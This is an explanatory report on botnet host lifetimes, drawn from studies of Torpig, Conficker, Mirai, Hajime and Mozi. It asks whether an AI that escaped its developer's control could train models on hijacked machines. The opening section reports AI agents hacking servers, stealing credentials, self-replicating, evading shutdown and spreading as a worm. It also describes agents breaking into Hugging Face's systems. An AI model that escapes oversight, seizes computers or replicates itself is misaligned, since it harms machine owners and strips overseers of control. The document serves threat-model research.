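# How long infected machines stay in botnets, and whether that is long enough to train an AI model

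## Botnets, training runs and the measures used to compare them

A botnet is a set of machines infected with malware that one operator can command together. Each infected machine is called a host, and it can be almost any internet-connected device, such as a laptop, an office server, a home router or a security camera. Criminals have mostly used botnets for jobs such as sending spam or flooding a website with traffic, which a host can abandon after ten minutes without much harm to the rest. An AI training run is one continuous computation that lasts days to months, and the machines that share it have to keep exchanging results the whole time. Meanwhile, the owners of infected machines reboot them, clean them and throw them out. Whether enough hosts stay for long enough has to be measured, and security researchers have spent years measuring how long infections last, for reasons unrelated to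 AI.

### Where the question comes from

AI safety researchers ask whether a botnet could train an AI model because they are concerned with a scenario in which an AI system escapes its developer's control and needs computers of its own. METR, a research organisation that tests how much AI systems can do unaided, named this scenario the "rogue replication threat model" in 2024. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) summarises METR's class of threat as autonomous agents that acquire resources and evade shutdown. This summary covers agents that rent servers as well as those that break into them.

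Published scenarios differ on which route such an agent would take. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) describes an agent inside an AI laboratory that obtains extra computing power through requests that look legitimate, copies itself to outside cloud servers with stolen credentials, and pays for more with cryptocurrency earned from bug bounties (rewards that companies pay for reports of security flaws). It does not use a botnet. The stolen credentials give it access to data-centre hardware until the cloud company notices, which is very different from controlling ten thousand home routers. In one of the fictional vignettes in *GPT 2030 and catastrophic drives* (2023), a model with a runaway drive to acquire information tries to hack into machines with GPUs, the processors that do most AI computation, to run more copies of itself.

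Two experiments from 2026 tested the hacking route. Air and colleagues, at Palisade Research, had AI models attack test servers that each had one deliberate flaw. The most successful, Claude Opus 4.6, broke in and set up a working copy of a smaller, freely downloadable model in 81% of the runs in which it did not refuse the task. The servers lacked the defensive layers of real ones, and each needed GPUs with enough memory to hold the copied model. Few internet-facing servers have such GPUs, and the team thinks that finding ones an AI could also reach and exploit is probably the main bottleneck outside the laboratory. Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, built a worm, which is malware that copies itself from machine to machine, and released it in an isolated network of 33 machines. The worm ran its language model on the GPU machines it had taken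 over, while weaker devices only extended its reach and sent their queries to those machines.

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, METR reported the following month. But Air and colleagues report that the UK AI Security Institute saw no spontaneous attempts at self-replication in its evaluations, even though the measured ability to self-replicate rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025.

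In this literature, hijacked machines only run finished models. Air and colleagues come closest to discussing training on them when they remark that a rogue frontier system would have to smuggle out or recreate its weights, also called parameters, which are the numbers that training produces. They add that the system might turn to distillation, which means training a smaller model to imitate a larger one. Whether hosts run or train a model matters a good deal for how long each has to last, because losing a host that runs a copy of a model loses the operator only that copy, while losing one during a training run may force the others to stop too.

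### How a machine joins a botnet and how it leaves

A machine joins a botnet when malware gets onto it and runs. On a home computer, this often happens because the user opens an attachment or a download. Routers and cameras are more often infected through a factory password the owner never changed or a flaw the owner never patched. The malware then contacts the operator's command and control, the servers or peer network through which the operator reaches the infected machines, or hosts. With central servers, every host reports to one of a few addresses, and defenders who seize those addresses can cut the operator off from all the hosts at once. In a peer-to-peer botnet, the hosts pass commands and files among themselves, so there is no central server to seize.

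Hosts leave botnets for several reasons, some permanently and some for only an hour. Malware that sits only in a device's working memory disappears when the device reboots, while persistent malware writes itself to permanent storage and survives. An owner, a security program or a manufacturer's update may remove the malware, or a customer may replace an infected router with a new one. Operators also compete for the same badly protected devices, and some malware deletes any rival it finds, so a machine can move from one botnet to another without ever being clean.

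A reboot removes the malware but leaves the weak password in place, so a machine can leave the botnet and rejoin it within hours. Researchers call this continual leaving and joining "churn". A takedown, in which police, courts or companies cut an operator off from a botnet or remove its malware, belongs in a separate category because it can remove very many hosts at once. A takedown can also leave the malware in place, in which case the machines are still infected but nobody commands them.

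### Four quantities that are easy to confuse

How long a botnet lasts can be measured in at least four ways. A session is an unbroken period in which a host stays in the botnet under one identifier, often its internet address. An infection spell runs from the first to the last sighting of an infection on one customer's line, including any reboots and reinfections in between. The size of the botnet over time is a daily or monthly count of hosts, regardless of which hosts they are. The operator's period of control is the time during which someone can issue commands to the botnet.

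A hypothetical botnet has 1,000 hosts. Each host reboots two days after infection, which wipes the malware, and the botnet reinfects it within minutes. Three days later, the owner removes the malware for good. Each day 200 hosts leave and 200 new ones join, so the botnet has 1,000 hosts every day of the year, although none stays for a week.

| Measure | Value in the invented botnet | What brings it to an end |
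|---|---|---|
| Session | 2 or 3 days | A reboot, a lost connection, a change of address |
| Infection spell | 5 days | Cleanup or replacement with no reinfection afterwards |
| Size over time | 1,000 hosts all year | Departures that outrun arrivals |
| Operator's period of control | 1 year | A takedown, an arrest, loss of interest |

A chart of this botnet's size would be a flat line, which shows that arrivals matched departures but not how long machines stayed. The mean stay can be calculated if the number of arrivals is also known, because the size of a steady botnet equals the arrivals per day multiplied by the mean stay in days. Here, 1,000 machines divided by 200 arrivals per day gives a mean stay of 5 days. Counting every machine ever seen would overstate the botnet's size, since 74,000 infections would pass through it over the year, with no more than 1,000 present at once.

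Measured session lengths have their own error because researchers see identifiers and have to infer which machines are behind them. If an internet provider gives a customer a new address overnight, one infected router looks like two short-lived hosts. Several infected machines behind one shared address can look like a single host that never leaves. Measuring how long each customer line stays infected avoids the first problem, but may count two infected devices in the same house as one.

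### Survival curves, half-lives and the host picked at random

An average doesn't show how infection lifetimes vary, so researchers plot a survival curve, which gives the share of infections still active after each length of time. The curve starts at 100% and falls, and the time at which it reaches 50% is the half-life, or median lifetime.

Suppose ten infections last 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 4, 6, 20 and 60 days. The median is 2.5 days and eight of the infections end within a week, but the other two raise the mean to 10 days. In skewed distributions like this one, with many short stays and a few very long ones, few infections last close to the mean. The median doesn't show how long the longer stays last. For example, Air and colleagues quote a median of 10 days for companies to detect an intrusion, which means that half of intrusions go unnoticed for longer than that, but not how much longer.

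A half-life also doesn't allow much extrapolation unless hosts drop out at a constant rate, with half gone after one half-life, three quarters after two, and so on. One of the ten infections is still alive after 30 days, which is twelve half-lives, whereas a constant rate would leave about one in 4,000. The hosts that survive the first few days are a different population (perhaps a server that nobody reboots), and they tend to stay infected much longer than a newly infected host.

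A snapshot of a botnet over-represents long infections. Suppose one infection of each of those ten lengths begins every ten days, indefinitely. The botnet then holds ten hosts on average. At a typical moment, six of them are on 60-day stays, two are on 20-day stays, and the other two are on shorter stays. A host picked at random at a random moment is very likely to be long-lived, because a 60-day infection is present on sixty times as many days as a 1-day infection. The mean stay of hosts picked this way is about 41 days, against 10 days for all infections. Statisticians call this length-biased sampling.

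An operator who started a training run on the ten hosts present would, on average, still have three of them after 30 days, whereas only one in ten newly infected hosts lasts that long. Measurements of new infections therefore understate how long hosts in an established botnet stay. But the replacements that join during the run are new infections, and most of them leave within a week. A study that follows hosts already present when it begins overstates how long an ordinary infection lasts. A 30-day study cannot record a 60-day stay, so its longest recorded lifetimes are only lower bounds.

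### What a training run asks of its machines

Training adjusts a model's parameters in steps. At each step, the machines run the model on a batch of examples, measure the error in its predictions, calculate a small change to each parameter that would reduce the error, and make those changes. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimates that training a model like DeepSeek v3, which has 671 billion parameters, takes about 235,000 steps.

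In the simplest way of sharing the work, every machine holds a full copy of the model and processes its own part of each batch. After each step the machines average their updates, so all copies remain identical. Long (2024) notes in *Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem* that the standard versions of this method assume a fixed set of equally capable machines and largely cannot tolerate faults. If one machine stops, the rest wait for an update that never arrives. Somebody then has to restart the run from the last checkpoint, a saved copy of the model in training, and the work done since then is lost. Machines also fail in data centres, where a run on 1,000 machines that each fail once in 1,000 days will have about one failure a day.

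Home internet connections make the averaging very slow. Epoch AI calculates that at a typical upload speed of 60 megabits per second, a single exchange of updates for the 671-billion-parameter model would take about 8 days and the whole run about 5,000 years. Developers reduce the delay by exchanging updates less often. In DiLoCo, a 2023 method, each machine takes up to 500 steps on its own before it shares the accumulated change, with a small loss of quality. The contributors to INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model trained on machines on different continents, trained separately for about 38 minutes at a time and then spent 7 minutes exchanging updates.

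With the longer interval between exchanges, a machine that leaves a run built to tolerate departures takes with it at most the work done since the last exchange. Long calls a run elastic if any machine can drop out or join at will without disrupting it, and describes a volunteer run on consumer hardware, with a changing set of machines, that finished in 22 days. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) describes peer-to-peer designs in which the network reorganises itself after a GPU fails and replacements fetch what they need from their peers. It uses "decentralised" only for pools that a community contributes with nobody in charge, and "distributed" for training under one coordinator at distant sites. A botnet fits neither definition well, because it has one operator in charge but home connections between the machines. The connections matter more for comparing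 lifetimes, so decentralised training here means training one model on machines in many places joined by ordinary internet links, whoever controls them.

How long a host must stay in the botnet depends on the design of the training run. Under the rigid method, it must stay until the end, or at least until the next checkpoint. Under an elastic method, it must stay long enough to download the current model and finish a few rounds of work. At 60 megabits per second, a 10-billion-parameter model stored at 32 bits per parameter takes about an hour and a half to download, so a host that stayed two hours would leave before finishing its first 38-minute round. For a host that stayed five days, the download would take little more than 1% of its time. Models too large for a single machine require hosts to stay even longer, because each host holds only a slice of the model, and when a host leaves, its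 slice is lost unless another host has a copy.

Epoch AI lists inconsistent availability among the difficulties of training over the internet and expects good engineering to overcome it. It is considering volunteers and companies that choose to take part and mostly leave one at a time. Botnet hosts can also be lost together, after a takedown or a manufacturer's update that reaches every device of one model in the same week. A survival curve based on individual departures does not show the risk of simultaneous loss. An elastic run that could continue despite losing 200 hosts a day would still stop if all 1,000 disappeared in an afternoon. A checkpoint stored elsewhere would preserve the work, but the run could resume only once the operator had found new hosts.

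## Counts of Conficker and Mirai over months and years

Researchers cannot inspect every infected machine, so they estimate a botnet's size from the traffic its hosts send, mostly with two tools. A sinkhole is a server that receives the connections infected hosts try to make to their operator. Defenders create one by taking over the domain names that the malware looks up to get instructions, and the sinkhole logs the time and source internet address of each connection. A network telescope is a block of unused internet addresses. There is no reason to send ordinary traffic there, but malware that finds new victims by trying addresses at random will eventually try these addresses too.

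Each tool misses some infected hosts. If a company firewall blocks a host's outgoing call, the host never appears in the sinkhole's log. A telescope records only hosts that are scanning for new victims, so it misses hosts while they pause scanning to carry out an attack. A more serious problem is that both tools log addresses, which don't correspond one-to-one with machines.

### Counting addresses, counting machines

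Counting IP addresses gives too high a number when machines change addresses and too low a number when they share one. To measure these errors, researchers need a botnet whose machines send some other identifier.

*Your Botnet is My Botnet* (Stone-Gross, Cova and colleagues, 2009) describes a takeover of Torpig, malware that stole bank logins and card numbers. Infected machines found their operator by computing a new domain name every week. The team, at the University of California, Santa Barbara, worked out the formula, registered the coming weeks' names before the criminals did, and received the whole botnet's traffic for ten days in January and February 2009. Each machine sent an identifier calculated from its hard disk, which stayed the same when its IP address changed. The identifier wasn't quite unique (the team found 2,079 clashes), so they combined it with details such as the version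 of Windows.

By this method the team counted 182,800 infected machines. Over the same ten days, 1,247,642 addresses contacted the server, nearly seven times as many. One machine alone used 694 addresses. There were about 13 addresses per machine in Germany, 2.9 in the United States and 1.75 in the Netherlands, so counting addresses made Germany appear to have twice as many infected machines as the United States when it had fewer than half as many. Counting addresses can also give too low a number, because machines on a private network can share an address. In one group of such networks, 9,336 infected machines used only 2,753 addresses.

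Counting addresses over shorter periods removes most of the inflation. Torpig's hosts called in every 20 minutes, and the numbers of addresses and machines differed by only 1.3% on average within an hour, but by 36.5% over a day. *Evaluating the Impact of AbuseHUB on Botnet Mitigation* (2016), an assessment of a Dutch cleanup programme, uses daily averages because earlier research had found that changing addresses distort counts only over periods longer than 24 hours. The Torpig figures suggest that a day is already too long where providers change addresses overnight.

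Counting identifiers can also overstate a botnet's size if they change when a device reboots. *The End of the Canonical IoT Botnet* (2023) covers Hajime and Mozi, two peer-to-peer botnets of internet-connected devices, from July 2022 to February 2023. The researchers logged more than 2 million identifiers for each botnet, but on an average day Hajime had only about 14,000 hosts and Mozi about 17,000. Mozi's cumulative count was about 150 times its average daily size.

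### Machines that go off at night

Hourly counts miss machines that are switched off during that hour. Torpig averaged about 48,500 hosts at a time, roughly a quarter of the machines the team saw over the ten days. Some of the rest became infected only during the study, in which the team estimated 49,294 new infections, and many others were switched off. The number online peaked at around nine in the morning Pacific time, when people in both the United States and Europe were at their computers, and was lowest twelve hours later.

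Dagon, Zou and Lee (2006), in *Modeling Botnet Propagation Using Time Zones*, found the same cycle in many botnets. Over six months, they worked with companies that manage domain names to redirect about 50 botnets, ranging from a few hundred to 350,000 hosts, to a sinkhole. The sinkhole held each connection open, which made hosts less likely to disconnect and reconnect under a new address. Connections from each region rose and fell every day, and the team suspected that people were turning their computers off at night.

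They built this into a standard model of how an infection spreads. The model multiplies the number of infected machines by α(t), the share of a region's vulnerable computers that are online at time t, scaled so that the busiest moment of the day equals 1. For a single time zone,

dI/dt = βα²(t) I(t) [N(t) − I(t) − R(t)] − γα(t) I(t)

where I is the number of infected machines, N the number originally vulnerable, R the number already cleaned or removed, β the rate at which an infected machine infects a vulnerable one, and γ the rate of removal. Infection depends on α squared because both machines have to be on. Removal depends on α once, on the assumption that, in most cases, only a machine that is switched on gets cleaned. With α fixed at 1 the equation becomes the ordinary epidemic model, which produces a smooth curve and fitted the sinkhole data from Europe much less well.

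In the largest botnet, Asia had roughly seven times as many infected machines as North America, and the number online in Asia peaked at about the time North America's was lowest. A botnet spread evenly over the continents would have a fairly steady number of machines online, but in one concentrated in a single region, a large share would go offline every night.

A training run that relied on such machines would lose many of them at once every evening. Most would come back in the morning still infected, provided the malware survived the shutdown, but their copies of the model would be out of date. If the model had 10 billion parameters, each machine would spend another hour and a half downloading a current copy. Routers and cameras should show much less of this cycle, because people seldom turn them off.

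### Conficker's slow decline

Conficker was a worm, first detected in November 2008, that infected Windows computers through a flaw Microsoft had just patched. Two months later about a third of all machines still lacked the patch. A December update to the worm let it also spread through USB sticks and shared folders with weak passwords.

Each infected machine computed a list of 250 domain names every day and tried them all. The operator could send instructions by registering any one of them, so defenders had to block every one. In early 2009 a coalition called the Conficker Working Group, which included Microsoft and the companies that run domain registries, began blocking them. Twice in March it missed some, and the attackers used the gaps to give part of the botnet a new version that computed 50,000 names a day and could also pass updates from machine to machine. In April that part installed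 a fake antivirus program. The attackers later abandoned the botnet, leaving a very large number of infected machines that nobody controlled.

Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten (2015), in *Post-Mortem of a Zombie*, used this as a natural experiment. With no operator adding features or evading defenders, changes in the number of hosts should mostly reflect how fast people cleaned or replaced their computers. The researchers, at Delft University of Technology, obtained the sinkhole's logs from February 2009 to September 2014 and concentrated on 62 countries. The sinkhole recorded 223 million addresses in 2009 and 120 million in 2013, far more than there were infected machines, so they averaged the number of addresses seen each hour. An hourly count captures only part of the botnet, but it can still measure the speed of decline if it captures a roughly constant share.

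The sinkhole also broke down at times, once for several weeks, and each breakdown looked like a sudden mass cleanup in the data. To correct for this, the team compared each weekly value with the median of the surrounding two months and discarded the 10% that differed most. They excluded India, where providers put many customers behind one address, and Malaysia, where the number of hosts swung for months in a way that suggested filtering at the country's border. China's count fell sharply near the end of 2010, and the team found signs that Chinese machines had moved to a newer type of address that the sinkhole couldn't observe. They divided each country's count by its number of broadband subscribers.

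All the countries followed a similar path. The number of infections grew quickly, levelled off and then fell gradually. The team described it with a curve in two parts, which meet at the peak, at time t_P:

- before the peak, bots(t) = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − t₀))), where r is the growth rate, K the ceiling towards which the number climbs, and t₀ the midpoint of the climb;
- after the peak, bots(t) = H e^(−γ(t − t_P)), where H is the height of the peak and γ the rate of decay per week (a different γ from the one in the model of Dagon and colleagues).

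The curve fitted every country closely, with R² values of 0.95 or higher. Epidemic models fitted worse in most countries. For some countries, different model settings fitted equally well, which made the settings useless for comparing cleanup between countries.

Most countries reached their peak number of Conficker infections around the end of 2010, nearly two years after defenders had cut off most of the botnet from its operator, because the worm kept spreading by itself until it ran out of unprotected machines. Infections then fell at a median rate of 0.009 a week, or 37% a year, which gives a half-life of about 77 weeks (ln 2 / 0.009), or a year and a half. Half-lives ranged from less than a year in the countries with the fastest decline to about 139 weeks in those with the slowest, where the rate was about 0.005 a week. At the median rate, a country would still have had about 18% of its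 peak number of infections in September 2014. Worldwide, nearly a million machines remained infected six years after the sinkholing began.

Several governments and industry bodies had set up national centres to speed up this kind of cleanup. Germany's, which opened in 2010, identified infected customers, notified them through their internet providers, and offered removal tools and a telephone helpline. Asghari and colleagues compared countries with and without such initiatives and found no clear difference in growth, peak or decay. The difference in decay rates could easily have arisen by chance (p = 0.54). But one group had only a handful of countries, so the test could have missed a modest benefit.

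The team also found that the centres had targeted the right machines, because most infected computers in these countries were on the networks of consumer internet providers, where the centres focused their work. Participants in Germany and the Netherlands said they had passed the Conficker data on to providers. The providers may have decided that a botnet without an operator wasn't worth the cost of contacting customers. If so, the slow decline is weaker evidence of how long people would tolerate an infection that was doing visible damage.

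Wealth and software habits explained much more. The peak share of broadband subscribers with an infection ranged from 0.01% in some countries to over 1% in others. Part of that gap came from differences in how many people still used Windows XP or Vista, which Conficker could infect. After allowing for this, an index of countries' digital development and the rate of software piracy together accounted for 78% of the remaining variation. Other things equal, peaks were about 5.5 times as high in countries with high piracy as in those with low piracy, and about 2.2 times as high in countries with low digital development as in those with high development. Users of pirated Windows often switch off automatic updates for fear of losing their copy, and those updates would have patched the flaw and removed the worm.

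These factors explain how many machines became infected in each country, but not how quickly the infections disappeared afterwards. The rate of decline correlated only weakly (0.26) with how quickly people abandoned Windows XP and Vista. In many countries Conficker declined more slowly than those versions of Windows did, so the owners of infected computers seem to have been slower than average to upgrade. Slow upgrades also leave computers vulnerable to other malware. In six weeks at the end of 2014, 15% of the addresses that contacted a sinkhole for GameOver Zeus, a more recent botnet, also appeared in Conficker's logs. The overlap fell to 6% when addresses were matched day by day, which reduces errors caused by computers changing addresses.

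### Mirai's rise, its rivals and its collapse

Mirai infected routers, security cameras and video recorders by trying factory usernames and passwords. Rebooting a device removed the malware. *Understanding the Mirai Botnet* (Antonakakis, April and colleagues, 2017) covers the botnet from its appearance on 1 August 2016 to the end of February 2017. The paper's population figures come from a network telescope, which recorded traffic sent to 4.7 million unused IP addresses.

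Mirai was easy to recognise because each packet it sent while looking for victims used the target's address as its sequence number, where normal software uses a random number. The team would have expected about 86 packets to match by chance, but found 116.2 billion, from 55.4 million addresses. Because addresses change, they estimated the botnet's size from the number of hosts scanning at the start of each hour, and treated a host as gone after 20 minutes without a packet from it. That cut-off is reasonable because a host trying five addresses a second, the slowest rate the team included, would hit the network telescope about once every three minutes.

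Mirai had 834 devices scanning within its first minute, and in its early hours the number doubled about every 75 minutes. After 20 hours it had infected 64,500 devices. The number fluctuated between 200,000 and 300,000 in September, then jumped to 600,000 at the end of November, after a new version began to exploit a flaw in the remote management system of home routers. Deutsche Telekom, a German provider whose customers lost service, patched its routers soon afterwards and the spike subsided. By late February about 100,000 infected devices remained. If the fall from 300,000 in September had been steady, the population would have halved about every 14 weeks, compared with 77 weeks for Conficker.

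Mirai's decline was unsteady and concentrated in particular networks. Between 21 September and 28 February, the number of infected devices at Telefónica Colombia fell by 38,589, or 98.5%. VNPT in Vietnam lost 90% of its infections, and Claro, a Latin American provider, lost 80%. These three networks accounted for about 30% of the total decrease among networks that shrank. Antonakakis and colleagues suggest that some network operators took action against Mirai, though telescope data can't show whether a provider filtered traffic or customers cleaned their devices. Ten networks had held 44% of all infections in September, so one company's decision could quickly remove a large part of the botnet, and a training run on these devices would lose them all at once.

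No single operator controlled all 600,000 devices. Mirai's author released its source code on 30 September, and other people began to run their own versions. The team traced 33 groups of control servers that shared no infrastructure with one another. The original botnet dominated domain lookups at one large American provider in late September and early October, then two newer botnets overtook it in mid-October. Lookups only roughly indicate a botnet's size, but they suggest that an operator's lead lasted weeks.

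When Mirai took over a device, it killed competing malware, including other copies of Mirai, and closed the ports that a rival might use to get in. Some operators attacked each other directly, and 47 of the 484 control-server addresses the team tracked were targets of Mirai attacks. A device that passed from one operator to another would have stayed in the total count throughout, even though its first operator had lost it.

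### The turnover hidden in a total

Conficker's half-life of 77 weeks is for the total number of infected hosts, which doesn't show turnover whether it is shrinking or steady. The table gives three combinations of arrivals and departures that would produce the same decline, assuming every host is equally likely to leave at any moment.

| New infections a week, per 100 hosts | Departures a week, per 100 hosts | Half-life of the total | Time until half of today's hosts have left |
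|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9 | 77 weeks | 77 weeks |
| 5 | 5.9 | 77 weeks | 12 weeks |
| 50 | 50.9 | 77 weeks | 10 days |

Over a three-month training run, an operator would lose about a tenth of the original hosts in the top row and almost all of them in the bottom row. The published graph would look the same in both cases.

For Conficker the true rate was probably nearer the top of the table than the bottom, since owners who rarely updated or replaced a computer would also be slow to clean it. But there was some turnover. Two North American providers told the Delft team that some customers caught the worm again soon after removing it, and reinfection was a major problem inside some companies. It is hard to judge the size of that effect from the sinkhole logs. Asghari and colleagues argue that new addresses appearing late in a week were probably old machines with changed addresses, because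 the daily count was stable. But the count would also be stable if new machines were replacing old ones. Their comparison of countries is better evidence that addresses were changing, because the number of addresses climbed much faster over a week in Germany, where addresses typically changed daily, than in the Netherlands, where customers could keep one for months.

Mirai must have had higher turnover than Conficker, because every reboot wiped the malware. The 200,000 to 300,000 devices infected in September 2016 therefore included an unknown number that had lost it and been reinfected, perhaps several times.

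Separating the two requires an identifier that stays with the machine. Torpig's hosts had one that survived reboots and address changes, and researchers could have used it to measure how long each infection lasted. But after ten days the criminals sent out an update with a new formula for the domain names, and the hosts stopped contacting the researchers' server.

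## Lifetimes of single devices in Hajime and Mozi

Torpig's lasting identifier came from the infected PC's hard disk. Routers and cameras have no identifier as convenient, but each device in a peer-to-peer botnet has its own ID, because the devices have to find one another to pass on files. Researchers who know the protocol can connect as an infected device would and collect these IDs. An ID stays the same when the device's internet address changes, but the malware makes a new one each time it starts. These IDs therefore allow good measurements of sessions, but measuring infection spells requires records from the customer's line.

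Hosts in Hajime and Mozi use the directory that the computers of BitTorrent users maintain together to keep track of who has which file.

### Listing Hajime every 16 minutes

Each day a Hajime host calculates a code from a file name and the date, and uses it to look up its instructions in a directory. It downloads them from another host and announces in the directory that it has a copy. Herwig, Harvey and colleagues, in *Measurement and Analysis of Hajime, a Peer-to-peer IoT Botnet* (2019), calculated the same codes and fetched the full list of announcements every 16 minutes from 26 January to 31 May 2018. Announcements expire after 32 minutes, so fetching this often would miss few hosts. The team also looked up the codes for neighbouring days, since some devices have the wrong date. They then connected to each listed host and recorded its public key, a 256-bit number unique to that host.

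The researchers collected 10,536,174 keys from Hajime. Until late March, about 40,000 hosts were online in any 20-minute interval. The operator then added a way of breaking into MikroTik routers, and within two days the number passed 93,000. It peaked at 95,746 in May, 31 hours after the operator added another way of breaking into devices. The running total of keys rose by about 84,000 a day on average, whereas it would have levelled off on the first day if the same 40,000 devices had stayed throughout.

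The team defined a host's lifetime as the time between the first and last sightings of its key. The median over the four months was about 5 hours. A failed connection in the middle of a host's stay doesn't affect this measure, but one at the start or end shortens it, and a key seen only once has a lifetime of zero.

The operator caused some of this turnover by updating Hajime's core program, which handles communication. When a host installs a new core program, it also makes a new key. Most hosts fetch updates at midnight UTC, so a core update produced matching spikes of apparent departures and arrivals, mostly of the same devices. To avoid this, the team also calculated lifetimes for two ten-day periods without core updates. From 8 to 18 March the median was 5.6 hours, and 18.3% of sessions lasted more than a day. From 14 to 24 April the median was 6.9 hours, and 23.7% lasted more than a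 day.

Between those periods, the mix of devices changed. Herwig and colleagues looked up their hosts in Censys, a service that scans the internet and identifies devices, and found that MikroTik's share rose from 0.79% on 23 March to about 80% on 25 March. They conclude that the new devices stayed longer. This is the closest the study comes to measuring lifetimes by device type, but the evidence is indirect because the operator also changed the malware several times in those weeks.

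### Why a reboot looks like a departure

A router that rebooted every night and was reinfected with Hajime by morning would appear in such a study as 365 hosts a year, each lasting less than a day. Each reboot would still remove the device from a training run, because it would lose whatever it was computing.

Mozi copies itself into a device's startup folders, so on most devices it runs again after a reboot. *The End of the Canonical IoT Botnet* describes Hajime as having no such mechanism and relying on reinfection, although Herwig and colleagues had seen its operator add one in March 2018 for the most common type of processor. Either way, the device returns under a new identifier.

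Böck, Levin and colleagues, in *How to Count Bots in Longitudinal Datasets of IP Addresses* (2023), decided against using Hajime's key to check their counting method, because the key often changed when a device rebooted and sometimes changed more often than the IP address. This may have happened in South Korea, where Herwig and colleagues found 39,368 keys at 1,948 addresses over the ten days in March, or about 20 keys per address. They attribute such high ratios to customers sharing an address, but one router per address would produce the same ratio if it restarted twice a day and changed its key each time.

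*The End of the Canonical IoT Botnet* argues that most new identifiers belong to old hosts that have restarted. The study monitored Hajime and Mozi in 2022 and 2023. By then, Hajime had received no update since 2018, and Mozi's operators had been arrested in June 2021. Botnets of this kind usually find most of the devices they can break into within days, so there can't have been many left to find. Yet on an average day, 9,822 new identifiers appeared in Hajime and 12,141 in Mozi, while Hajime shrank by only about 12 hosts a day and Mozi by about 1. If every new identifier had been a new device, Mozi would have infected and lost about 2.5 million devices in eight months without an operator, which is much less plausible than the same devices restarting repeatedly.

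Reboots don't explain all the differences in session length. Herwig and colleagues cite an earlier study in which home routers rebooted about once a day in developing countries and about once a month in developed ones. American hosts should therefore have had longer sessions than Indian or Brazilian ones, but theirs were generally shorter. Most American hosts also had a different type of processor from most Brazilian ones, so the comparison is between different devices as well as different households. Malware can also crash without a reboot, and Böck and colleagues mention that some versions of Mirai often did.

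The method that Böck and colleagues developed gives a rough idea of how many devices are behind the changing identifiers. It doesn't use the keys. For each internet provider, it takes the number of addresses A seen over a period of length T and corrects for how long that provider's customers keep an address:

hosts ≈ A × the average of d / (d + T)

where d is the length of one address assignment. The team measured d with small devices that volunteers run on their home connections. If a provider changes every address daily, the factor for a week is 1/8, so eight addresses count as one host. (A week that starts partway through a day overlaps eight assignments.)

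The team applied this to 36 networks in the Hajime data, over 28 days without updates. It estimated about 4,100 hosts on an average day, 5,900 over a week and 7,300 over the four weeks. The four-week total is less than twice the daily one, which suggests that many of the same devices kept coming back. This evidence is weak, though, because the method can't distinguish one device that used eight addresses from eight devices that each stayed for a day, so it undercounts when new hosts replace old ones. The 36 networks also contained only 1.5% of the addresses in the data.

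### Mozi after its kill switch

In late 2023, someone sent Mozi's hosts an update that replaced the malware and stopped all network activity. Many accounts at the time called this "kill switch" a complete takedown. *MoZombie* (Mohammed, Smaragdakis and Griffioen, 2026) names Mozi's creators and the Chinese authorities as possible senders.

The Delft University of Technology team looked for surviving hosts in 2025. They set up about 2,300 decoy addresses that accepted connections and recorded any attempt to infect them. They also ran a program that contacted known hosts every five minutes and collected their lists of other hosts. On an average day they found 12,501 infected hosts, compared with about 17,000 in the 2022–23 study. The two studies used different methods, so the counts give only a rough measure of the decline, and they don't show how far Mozi fell immediately after the kill switch.

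The median lifetime was 10.44 hours and the mean 48.82 hours. Both are longer than in 2022–23, but the two studies measured lifetimes differently, so the increase doesn't show that devices had become more stable. The earlier researchers contacted each known host every minute and dropped it after half an hour of silence. Mohammed and colleagues calculated lifetimes from hosts that reached their decoys, and a host trying addresses at random would reach the few decoys only occasionally. They would have missed many short sessions, which raises the median, and caught only the middle of many long ones, which lowers it.

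Mozi can maintain its size without an operator because every host stores a copy of the malware and supplies it to the next victim. The team counted 165,989 devices acting as download servers. Nearly all the hosts were also still scanning for victims. Of the 172,706 that appeared in host lists but never contacted the decoys, all but 6,065 sent packets to a larger network telescope. The newest flaw the hosts exploited dated from 2022, and many owners evidently hadn't patched even the older ones.

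A device that reboots therefore soon rejoins, either because Mozi restarts with it or because another host reinfects it. Thousands of devices leave each day, but most return, so Mozi needs new devices only to replace those that owners patch or discard. The 2022–23 figures suggest that this permanent loss is small compared with the daily turnover. Mohammed and colleagues don't establish how Mozi recovered from the kill switch, but any host that missed the update could have continued to infect others.

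New vulnerable devices also still go online. In September 2025, the number of infected addresses at one Pakistani provider rose from 4 to 1,014, and most of the attacks from those addresses exploited a flaw in an old Netgear home router. The team ruled out changing or shared addresses as the cause and suggests that somebody connected a batch of old or discontinued devices.

Nobody seems to be commanding these hosts. They still share five old instruction files, and Mohammed and colleagues saw no new ones. The two most common files direct hosts to report to a web address that appears to be offline. The team thinks the original operators could revive the botnet, because the hosts still follow the old instructions.

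### The hosts that stay

| Botnet and period | Source | Median session | Mean session |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hajime, January to May 2018 | Herwig and colleagues | about 5 hours | not reported |
| Hajime, July 2022 to February 2023 | *The End of the Canonical IoT Botnet* | 5.55 hours | 96.7 hours |
| Mozi, July 2022 to February 2023 | *The End of the Canonical IoT Botnet* | 7.32 hours | 41.13 hours |
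| Mozi, 2025 | Mohammed and colleagues | 10.44 hours | 48.82 hours |

In studies that report both the mean and median session length, the mean is at least four times the median, because a minority of sessions last very long. In Mozi in 2022–23, half of the sessions lasted less than 7.32 hours, and together these made up at most 9% of the total time that hosts spent in the botnet. On an average day, 8,457 Mozi identifiers had already been active for more than a day, which was about half the number of hosts in the botnet at any one time.

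Hajime's mean lifetime of 96.7 hours probably overstates the time its hosts were online. An average day had 22,249 identifiers, of which 9,822 were new, so each identifier appeared on about 2.3 days on average. An unbroken stay of 96.7 hours would cover at least four days, so the time from first to last sighting must often have included days when the host was unreachable.

Mozi's design makes its longest-lasting hosts easy to find. Each host keeps a list of 128 others and doesn't remove one that still replies, so hosts that never leave end up on many lists. Mohammed and colleagues found 710 hosts that appeared more than 5,000 times in the lists they collected over about four months. About 97% of all hosts had listed at least one of the 710, and 83 of the 710 stayed active for the entire period. The 710 had a mean lifetime of 13 days, which the paper compares with the median of about 10 hours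 for ordinary hosts. Comparing means is fairer, and the 710 still lasted more than six times as long as ordinary hosts, whose mean was about two days.

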